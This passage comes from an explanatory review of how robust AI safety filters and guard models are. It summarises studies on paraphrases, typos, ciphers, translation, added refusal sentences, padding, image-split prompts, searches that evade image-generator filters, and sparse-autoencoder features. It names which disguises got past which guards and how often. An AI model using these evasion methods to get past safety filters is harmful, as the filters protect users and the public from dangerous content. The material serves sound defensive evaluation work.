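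| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model was more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on the generator's concepts. The significance tests cover only the random changes, but the attack results are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests each test used about 200 pictures. At that sample size, the 15.5-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the 3-point gap easily could be. Zhang and colleagues also computed mathematical certificates using randomized smoothing, and neither design did consistently better on them.

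### What carries over to safety filters

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a verdict stays the same after rewording, because flipping a concept changes what the picture shows. A bird with different wing markings may belong to a different species, so the new label may be correct. In the lock example, removing "wants to get in without a key" could turn the request into a question about fitting a new lock, which the filter should allow. Latent noise doesn't keep the meaning fixed either, since noise of size 0.3 flipped about two of the 15 bird concepts on average. The prediction flip rate therefore measures sensitivity to changes in meaning, so a low rate isn't always good.

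The attack results are more relevant to text filters, because they show that a concept layer can help against one kind of attack and hurt against another. The percentages don't carry over to text, and neither does the bottleneck model's small disadvantage under random changes. The attack on bird pictures edited the generator's concepts before the generator produced the picture. Someone typing a request can't do that, but they can look for wording that lowers one of the filter's concept scores. How easy that is depends on the text classifiers that produce the scores.

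### What a changed word does to sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If a is the vector of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = φ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Here z contains one number per feature, and φ sets most of them to zero. Training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible while keeping few features active. People or another language model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers have found features that respond to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, which is a reason to expect them to respond to an idea however it is worded.

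Some features respond to more than their names suggest. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an autoencoder on a small Llama model and kept the 134 of its 8,192 features that responded to meaningful words. All 134 responded to several categories of harm. The paper's best filter blocked a prompt if at least eight of these features were active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts that a language model had rewritten as indirect questions, compared with 39.2% for a small version of Llama Guard 3. But it also blocked 21.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard blocked none, so the comparison doesn't show which would catch more at the same false alarm rate.

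Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the active features change when one token of a text changes. They compared the k most active features before and after:

overlap = number of features in both lists / k

Their attacker had access to the internals of the language model and the autoencoder, and used gradients to choose the token. On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a single change reduced the overlap to between 20% and 30%. For comparison, Li and colleagues chose pairs of unrelated texts with less than 30% overlap. The attacker could also switch most of the individual features they targeted on or off, and attempts to switch one off succeeded about 90% of the time.

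These attacks aren't designed to preserve meaning, and one token is a large part of a request that is only 10 to 20 tokens long. In a second test, closer to ordinary rewording, Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average feature overlap with the original was between 66% and 73% across five autoencoders. Yet none of the individual features they tracked, which were the strongest and weakest for each text, switched on or off, so most of the change was probably among features in between.

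*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out even if its own score barely changes, because another feature's score rises slightly. In one example with k = 128, a paraphrase moved a feature from rank 128 to rank 155, so it was no longer active. Among the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

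Rare features were much less stable than common ones. In the largest autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained on GPT-2, rare features stayed active after a paraphrase 58.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for common ones. This matters for safety filters because features for subjects such as weapon-making are likely to be rare. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but made rare features less stable. A new training method raised their stability from 46.7% to 55.5% on new texts with GPT-2, but had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B.

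A feature that detects a particular spelling should switch off when a paraphrase changes that spelling, so a feature that disappears isn't always faulty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studied features that do not reappear in a retrained autoencoder, and found that their descriptions often involved letter patterns, capital letters or punctuation. If a synonym mostly displaces features of this kind, part of the 30% fall in overlap is correct behaviour.

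### Unstable explanations and lost information

Even when the active features change, the language model's activations may still contain the information that a request is harmful. To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes directly on those activations for four concepts, including harmful requests. On texts altered by their attack, the harmful-request probe's miss rate rose by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, by 0.8 points for Gemma 2 9B, and not at all for Llama 3 8B. The largest rise for any of the four concepts was 4.5 points. They didn't run the probes on the synonym versions, but those involve a milder change.

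The attack therefore made the explanation unstable but left the information about harm in the activations, where a classifier could still recover it. A filter that blocks a request when a "lock-picking" feature is active would fail if that feature fell below the cutoff, while a probe on the same activations could still catch the request. If an operator uses the features only to explain a probe's verdicts, swapping in a synonym may change the stated reason even when the verdict stays correct. However, no attack was aimed at the probes, so their low miss rates don't show that they would withstand one.

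Sparse autoencoders can also discard useful information that the model's activations contain. In work reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts with some disguises and tested them on prompts with others. A linear probe on the raw activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly under the new disguises, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features nearly matched it on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse on the new ones. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered a linear probe's performance by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

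Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this experiment doesn't test how well autoencoders find concepts. He argued that even with a perfect set of concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them might not generalise better than one that uses all the activations. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that a large gap still suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. If Marks is right, the result counts against the broader idea that relying on a few named concepts makes a filter robust.

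The choice of concept matters too. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained probes on plainly worded requests and tested them on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. The paper counted "harmless" as the correct answer for these disguised requests, to test whether a probe could detect the loss of the refusal signal. By that measure, a probe on features linked to refusal scored 85% for Gemma and 66% for Llama, while a probe on all the activations scored 52% and 3%. A safety filter should label the same requests harmful, so as filters the refusal probes would have caught only 15% and 34% of them, and the probes on all the activations 48% and 97%. The disguises that stopped the model from refusing also weakened the features that the refusal probes used.

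Other comparisons have mixed results, and most measure general accuracy rather than stability under rewording. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues) found that autoencoder features outperformed the model's hidden states on safety-related tasks. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that features have an advantage when computing power is limited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several apparent successes with simpler methods. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. The best features were about 80% accurate on familiar data and linear probes about 90%, but the accuracy of both varied widely on new datasets.

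Named features may be more useful for checking a filter's training data than for making its decisions. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked well because only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, a probe could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless, and someone might have got past it by rephrasing a harmful instruction as a question.

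## How often does rewording or disguising a request change the verdict?

Some filters almost never change their verdict when a request is reworded in English, but a simple cipher gets past most of the filters researchers have tested. This evidence comes from static tests, which use a fixed set of altered inputs. Failures tend to be more common when the altered request is further from the original wording, but failure rates vary just as much from one filter to another.

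### Paraphrased replies

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The guards judged replies, not requests. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. It then paraphrased them and discarded any paraphrase that it judged to have a different meaning. Each guard scored the safety of every version from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 counted as unsafe.

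They calculated the label flip rate separately for replies that the guard had originally scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or more):

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
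| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

A flip in the first column means at least one paraphrase turned a confident block into a pass. At face value, half of the replies that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently blocks would get through in some other wording, while only 1 in 400 of those it confidently passes would be blocked.

The rates in the first column are probably based on few replies. Rates of 50%, 75% and 60% could come from as few as two, four and five replies. They could also come from hundreds, but some of the training methods that Pinneri and Louizos tried left the confidently unsafe group empty, which suggests that it was small. If five of ten replies flipped, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The confidently safe group for Granite Guardian 8B must have had more than 1,500 replies, because its rate was 0.06% and even one flip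 among 1,500 would be 0.07%.

The average flip rate of 44.53% for Llama Guard 3 8B gives the three groups equal weight, although the safe group probably holds most of the replies. If the safe group had 1,500 replies and the other two had 20 each, the same rates would mean that about 2% of all replies flipped.

The same small model also wrote and checked the paraphrases, so it may have missed changes of meaning that it introduced itself. Requiring the checker to be at least 98% confident would have raised the share of accepted pairs that people also rated very similar from 64% to 92%, but it would have accepted only 6.5% of the true matches. In one of the paper's examples, the original text says that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from society, and the paraphrase recommends separating them "for their own protection". Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score rose from 0.26 for the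 original to 0.87 for the paraphrase, which is milder but still objectionable. A model can easily soften hateful sentences when paraphrasing them but is unlikely to make polite ones hateful, so this drift would inflate the flip rate more for unsafe replies than for safe ones.

Pinneri and Louizos also used paraphrases that people had written and checked, including 19 ways of declining a request. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of these an average safety score of at least 0.959. But for 12 of the 19, the score differed from the original refusal's by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt, which is enough to flip the verdict. The paraphrases almost certainly keep the original meaning, so these are real errors, though apparently rare. They are also false alarms, which annoy users but don't let anything harmful through.

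### Training a guard to be consistent

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. The method needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores, where higher means safer. If five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, their average is 0.56, and training towards it would make the guard pass all five. The method instead uses a percentile chosen by how skewed the scores are after conversion to log-odds. Here a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35, and the guard learns to block all five. If a few score much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

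Training cut the equally weighted average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth. Training towards the plain average often produced fewer flips still, but accuracy fell because the guards moved towards labelling everything safe.

Because the guard learns from its own scores, it can also become consistently wrong. ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate fell from 35% to 6.5%, but it still classified only 49% of BeaverTails replies correctly, about the same as random guessing.

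The gains carried over only partly to styles that the guards had not seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The flip rate for confidently unsafe replies fell for all six guards, most sharply for Llama Guard 3 1B, from 85% to 27%. But four of the other twelve rates rose. The rate for confidently safe replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B and from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B. If most replies are in the safe group, these two guards may have flipped their verdicts more often overall after training.

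Comparing groups before and after training can also be misleading because replies can move between them. For example, temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. This can pull scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict changes. Yet Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. This is probably because many stable replies moved into the group. Some of the improvement from consistency training could have the same cause, although some verdicts did change, since accuracy on BeaverTails rose.

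### Changes of style

A test with human labels for every version gives a less alarming picture of Llama Guard. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with the originals in at least 99% of cases. These are the miss rates of four guard models:

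| Guard model | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful replies, each one accounts for two percentage points, so only the larger differences mean much. Storytelling made the HarmBench classifier miss 12 more harmful replies and ShieldGemma miss 10 more. Llama Guard missed one fewer, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%.

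Several differences could explain the contrast with the 50% flip rate for the same Llama Guard model. Eiras and colleagues tested one rewrite at a time, whereas a label flip rate counts a reply if any of several paraphrases changes the verdict. They also used human labels, which rule out most cases where a rewrite changed the meaning. Finally, they tested replies to harmful requests from a jailbreak benchmark, and these replies may be easier to classify than borderline statements about social groups.

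More recent guards seem to be even steadier. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) studied guards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It compared each guard's flip rate with its rate under a placebo control, to separate the effect of wording from flips that would have happened anyway. The changes included typos, four styles written by language models and a human paraphrase. General-purpose models used as guards flipped at most 1.4 percentage points more often than under the placebo. Two purpose-built guards did slightly worse, at 3.5 and 1.8 points. Wording affected false alarms more than misses. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one small model's false alarm rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0.

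A placebo control would have improved the older studies too. If a guard's verdict on a borderline request varies slightly with any change to the input, anyone testing without a control will attribute all of that variation to the paraphrase.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

Guards whose verdicts rarely change under paraphrase can still depend heavily on particular phrases. When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, its reply is usually harmless, so a guard may learn to treat refusal phrases as proof that a reply is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked how refusals were labelled in two training sets for guard models. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuardMix were labelled harmless, and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train were labelled harmful.

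They then added one sentence of refusal to harmful replies and changed nothing else. A filter should still block these replies, because they give the user the same instructions. Few readers would call them paraphrases, though, since a reply that declines to help and then explains how to pick a lock contradicts itself.

Feng and colleagues added three refusal sentences, one at a time, to each reply and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, a refusal at the start of the reply changed the verdict on 37.7% of the harmful replies in one test set. Three unrelated sentences changed it on only 0.7%. WildGuard had originally caught 67.4% of the harmful replies, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, a refusal at the end changed the verdict on 59.4%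 of the harmful replies.

Other guards were less affected. Llama Guard 3 8B's rate ranged from 2.8% to 23.9%, depending on the test set and the position of the sentence, and Qwen3Guard 8B's never exceeded 6.0%. Two guards trained on data with a wider variety of safe replies were barely more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences. This is consistent with the training data causing the problem, although the guards also differ in other ways. The effect on WildGuard grew as the inserted phrase became a more complete refusal, from 4.6% for a two-word fragment to 21.4% for the full sentence it came from. WildGuard was therefore responding to the meaning of the inserted sentence when it should have judged the rest of the reply.

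To reduce the error, Feng and colleagues switched off the components of each guard that were most responsible for it, at most 8.6% of those they considered. Across seven guards, the average rate of such flips at the start of a reply fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in ordinary performance. The repair also worked on other test sets and in other positions. However, the main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they don't show how well it handles refusals worded differently.

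Harmless padding can have a similar effect. Eiras and colleagues placed harmless answers before and after each of 50 harmful replies, and WildGuard missed all of them. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 4% to 28%. The HarmBench classifier withstood this padding, but its miss rate reached 94% as the researchers appended longer harmless text. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four guards on the unaltered replies, so accuracy on those replies was a poor predictor of accuracy on padded ones.

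### Translation and other notations

A faithful translation keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word. How well a guard copes depends largely on the guard. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared guards on a multilingual test set using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Arabic |
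|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 41.5 | 17.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict setting) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 75.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 46.6 |

WildGuard performs very well in English but very poorly in Arabic. Llama Guard's performance varies least across languages because it is mediocre in all of them. These results are averages for each language, so they don't show how many individual prompts received a different verdict after translation.

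*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* compared guards' verdicts on the same instructions in different languages. Every guard whose verdicts changed at all was affected more by translation than by paraphrase, and the two purpose-built guards that reacted to paraphrases reacted two to three times as strongly to translations. The paper concludes that such guards have learned the language of a request as a feature.

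Translation doesn't always help the attacker, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested how safely models respond to translated prompts, and for 22 model configurations English was the least safe language. Poor translation doesn't seem to account for the differences between languages, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the paper's measure of language effects.

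The same test is cleaner with agents, because software can express one action in several notations without changing its meaning. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrote the tool calls that agents make, such as a command to delete a file, as Python code or as shell commands. The verdicts of large general-purpose models hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change any verdicts on one of the two test sets, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed one additional unsafe step out of 352. Several specialised guards did much worse. Shell notation raised the false alarm rates of three of them by 27, 30 and 47 percentage points.

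StepGuard, a specialised guard, stayed within 1.1 points of its placebo rate. Its training examples showed different actions in the same context, so it had to learn what distinguishes a dangerous action from a safe one. An earlier guard from the same group changed its verdict 15.6 points more often than under the placebo. Training therefore seems to matter as much as size, although one comparison between two guards isn't enough to establish that.

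### Misspellings, ciphers and veiled wording

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Thirteen were guard models, and the other two were versions of a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard. The researchers used software to pick out the keywords in each prompt, then altered those words in various ways. They made most of the same alterations to the harmless prompts, which is essential for interpreting the results.

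One typo in each keyword was often enough to cause a miss. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard model at the time, missed 1% of the original prompts and between 6% and 13% with any one kind of typo. If an attacker could pick the most effective of five kinds for each prompt, it missed 20%. Camouflage, such as removing the vowels or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, raised this best-case figure for the attacker to 32%. (The paper's text gives 30%, but its table of results gives 32%.)

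Granite Guardian looked far more robust. Its four versions missed at most 5% of misspelled prompts and 7% of camouflaged ones, even with the best choice for each prompt. The harmless prompts show how it achieved part of this:

| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard 3 8B: missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: false alarms | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: missed | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
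| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| One wrong letter per keyword | 13% | 2% | 1% | 27% |
| Spaces between letters | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Lookalike symbols | 10% | 21% | 0% | 92% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 74% | 3% | 21% | 74% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Character codes | 71% | 48% | 0% | 100% |

Granite Guardian blocked every harmful prompt written with lookalike symbols, but it also blocked 92% of the harmless prompts written that way, so it was mostly detecting odd spelling. When prompts had spaces between the letters, it missed 1% of the harmful ones and blocked none of the harmless ones, so it can recognise harmful requests despite some disguises.

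An operator may not mind blocking lookalike symbols, since few people use them innocently. But a filter should not block someone who has lost a key and types "lokcsmith". The smallest change in the table made Granite Guardian block more than a quarter of harmless prompts, and an older version blocked 62%.

Several guards could no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when the prompts were written in cipher. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B passed every prompt in Morse code and blocked every prompt in character codes, whether harmful or not. Llama Guard did worse than guessing on character codes, blocking 29% of the harmful prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. When Bassani and Sanchez chose the most effective of three ciphers for each harmful prompt, 12 of the 15 models missed every prompt, and the other three each missed at least 43%.

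An enciphered request that gets past the filter does harm only if the protected model can decode it and answers it. Bassani and Sanchez did not test whether this happens.

Veiled wording is harder to fix because there is nothing to decode. For example, someone might ask how to persuade a stubborn door to open without troubling its key. Bassani and Sanchez wrote such versions by hand, since automatic methods often changed the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of them, and the other models missed between 3% and 51%. Granite Guardian again did best, missing 3% to 9%. But the results include no veiled versions of harmless prompts, so it isn't clear whether Granite Guardian detected the harmful meaning or just flagged unusual phrasing.

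### Requests in several messages or pictures

A user can also disguise a request without changing its words, for example by splitting it over several messages or putting the text in pictures. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose the strict standard that a safe response to one form of a request should guarantee a safe response to every equivalent form. They tested whether chatbots refused, not whether separate filters blocked the request, so their percentages don't apply directly to filters. Their method is still useful because it tests each harmful request in several linked versions.

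Splitting text over several messages made little difference on average. Attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% in several. But of all the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% worked only in a single message. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently on another try. But chance alone would tend to produce similar numbers in both directions, so the imbalance suggests that splitting did help against this model.

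Pictures had a larger effect. Attacks that spread the text over several pictures succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a single picture. GPT-4o gave a harmful response to 10% of the plain text requests and to between 37% and 50% of those spread over several pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, was slightly more vulnerable to single pictures. Resisting attacks with one structure is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks with another.

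Some disguises failed mainly because the models couldn't understand them. Pictures of text in Welsh or Tamil succeeded only 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the English equivalents. Broomfield and colleagues found that the models properly understood 2.8% of the instructions in the Welsh and Tamil pictures.

Their proposed defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, reverses the disguise before judging the request. A language model first rewrites the whole input, including any pictures, as a plain English instruction, and the chatbot answers that version. If the chatbot refuses, the system returns the refusal. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original input. The decoding step that Ahmed and colleagues added also reverses the disguise first, but only for Base64.

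Broomfield and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with the two types of image attack that had worked best against it. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's existing NeMo Guardrails system lowered the attack success rate almost as much, to 7%, but refused 42% of harmless requests.

The defence works only if the rewriting model can interpret the input at least as well as the chatbot can. Broomfield and colleagues ensured this by using GPT-4o for both, so every request needs an extra pass through a large model. The rewriter also processes the attacker's text, so an attacker who knew about the rewriter could try to mislead it.

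### Familiar tests and new prompts

A guard may do well on a published test because its developers trained it on similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

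These accuracy figures mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything loses accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at spotting harm. Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmful prompts overall, which makes it possible to estimate the share caught in each set:

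| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19% to 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46% to 53% |

The drop for Qwen3Guard is real, but Llama Guard's apparent 26-point loss comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. Llama Guard was about equally poor at spotting harm on both sets.

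Even for Qwen3Guard, the result doesn't show that rewording caused the failures. The new prompts are different requests, often framed as business or research questions, and there are no plainly worded versions to compare them with. Some may not deserve to be blocked. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want a chatbot to answer. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it.

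Bassani and Sanchez provide better evidence of memorisation, because they reworded a known attack and kept its logic. The attack is a published template that hides a request inside layers of fiction. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed at most 2% of harmful prompts in the original template. It also blocked at least 99% of harmless prompts in three of the template's five settings, which suggests it was recognising the template. After the rewrite, it missed between 28% and 52% of harmful prompts, depending on the setting. ShieldGemma 9B's miss rate, with the best setting for each prompt, rose from 33% to 80%.

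Training on altered prompts can therefore improve a guard's score more than its ability to recognise meaning. Developers use this approach widely, including Anthropic, which trains its Constitutional Classifiers on augmented data. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest gains. They added small trainable components to Llama Guard 3 8B to correct its internal representations and redirect its attention, and trained these components on 300 ordinary and 300 altered examples. They then tested the guard against 12 attack methods that change characters, words or whole sentences. Its average accuracy under attack rose from 2% or 3% to more than 92% on two datasets, and from 22% to 87% on the third. Its accuracy on unaltered examples fell from 100% to 92%.

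The starting score of 100% is partly due to the method, because Lv and colleagues accepted a label only if Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool and a human check agreed on it. The training examples also came from the same three datasets as the test. More importantly, Lv and colleagues do not say whether they ran the attacks again on the improved guard. Many of these methods search for a change that makes one particular model give the wrong verdict. If the test reused changes found against the old guard, it shows only that the new guard resists those changes, and a new search might find others that work. Rewriting whole sentences remained the most effective attack on the third dataset, where two such methods left the guard 73% and 66% accurate.

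A single harmful input that passes proves that a filter has a weakness, but no number of blocked inputs can prove that it has none. At the usual 95% confidence level, a filter that catches all 100 prompts in a test could still miss up to 3% of similar prompts from the same source, and the limit does not apply to prompts from elsewhere. Granite Guardian's near-perfect score on the fictional template gave almost no indication of how it would perform when the template was reworded. Bassani and Sanchez therefore warn readers not to treat their own good scores as evidence of general robustness.

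## How well do concept filters on image generators hold up?

Testers can check whether a disguised request to an image generator still works by looking at whether the picture shows the banned content. Tests of chatbot filters often don't establish whether the disguised request would have worked.

### How a similarity filter decides

A text-to-image system turns the prompt into an embedding. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding, until a picture appears. Yang and colleagues group filters by what they examine. Text filters check the prompt's words or its embedding, and image filters check the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter combines the two by comparing the picture with concepts written as text.

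A similarity filter blocks a prompt or picture with embedding e if its cosine similarity to any stored concept vector cᵢ exceeds that concept's threshold τᵢ:

cos(e, cᵢ) = (e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > τᵢ

Suppose an operator bans pictures of lock-picking with a similarity threshold of 0.80. The prompt "a man picking a lock" scores 0.82, so the filter blocks it. An attacker can get past the filter with a prompt that scores 0.79, even if it still looks related to lock-picking.

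Scores from a real filter can also fall close to the threshold. Yang and colleagues rescaled the score of Stable Diffusion's filter so that the threshold was 0.5. Plainly worded banned prompts averaged 0.546, and the disguised versions that got through averaged 0.441.

### A search that checks the picture

SneakyPrompt, an automated search by Yang and colleagues, replaced the words most likely to trigger the filter with made-up strings of letters, trying up to 60 times per prompt. An attempt succeeded only if it got past the filter and produced a picture that matched the original prompt, whereas older attacks on text classifiers counted any wrong verdict as a success.

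| Filter | What it examines | Got through | Got through when reused | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 78.8% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture and concepts | 100% | 69.4% | 9.5 |
| Image classifier | Picture | 100% | 71.5% | 17.2 |
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings | Picture | 100% | 69.7% | 22.3 |
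| DALL·E 2's own filter | Unknown | 57.2% | 100% | 24.5 |

A prompt that has passed a text filter once will always pass it again if the filter hasn't changed, because the words are the same. It may not pass a filter that checks the picture again, because the generator starts from different noise each time and produces a different picture.

Searching made a large difference. The handmade examples in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* got past Stable Diffusion's filter only 33.3% of the time in the same comparison, though there were few of them. Yang and colleagues also suggest that larger filters are more robust, but their evidence is mostly the text classifier, which was by far the largest. Among the image filters, a classifier with about 0.2 million parameters took more attempts to defeat than one with 2.3 million.

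Yang and colleagues checked whether the content survived by using CLIP to compare each picture with the original prompt. The average similarity was 0.298 for pictures made from the original prompts with the filter off, and between 0.267 and 0.291 for pictures made from the disguised prompts. This is a rough check, because most of the words in each prompt had not changed. A picture could leave out the lock pick and still have a high similarity because it matched the man, the door and the lighting.

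They also used FID, a measure of how much two collections of pictures differ. Compared with real sensitive pictures, the unfiltered generator's sensitive pictures had an FID of 113, and pictures of cats and dogs had an FID of 299. The disguised prompts scored between 129 and 187, so most of the pictures probably kept the banned content. But prompts reused on DALL·E 2 scored 243. They all passed the filter, yet many may no longer have produced what the attacker wanted. (FID is less reliable for small collections, so this is only a hint.)

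### Comparing a prompt with many examples

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a prompt with one concept at a time is too fragile. An attacker can adjust the prompt until its similarity to the concept is just below the threshold for blocking, and the filter's yes-or-no answer shows when this has worked.

Their system first adjusts the prompt's embedding with a small network trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then finds the 11 nearest examples in a harmful set and the 11 nearest in a harmless set, and a second network classifies the prompt by its distances to both groups. Using several neighbours instead of one can prevent some false alarms. In one case, a single word placed a harmless prompt nearest to an explicit concept, but the system allowed the prompt based on the whole group. If the system classifies a prompt as harmful,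 it still generates a picture but blurs the regions that contribute most to the harmful content.

Across four sets of prompts, the system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector had found in the unprotected generator's pictures, while Stable Diffusion's image filter removed 71% to 75%. However, all four sets came from earlier work, and nobody had optimised the prompts against the new system. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the two SneakyPrompt sets as a test against adaptive attackers, but those prompts were optimised against other filters. A prompt that barely passes one filter may be easy for a different kind of filter to catch. The results therefore show that the system handles known disguises, but a new search run against it might still succeed.

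Blurring may not stop the attacker from getting feedback either. SneakyPrompt already scored every returned picture against the original prompt, and an attacker could score blurred pictures the same way. Those scores might even be more informative than a block, since they would measure how close each attempt came.

The paper's results are also inconsistent. On one SneakyPrompt set, the main comparison gives a removal rate of 99.5%, but a later test of the system's components gives 92.8% for the same complete system. The system flagged about 99% of SneakyPrompt prompts, so blocking every flagged prompt should have removed nearly all the nudity, but the paper reports a removal rate of only 74.5% for a version that does this.

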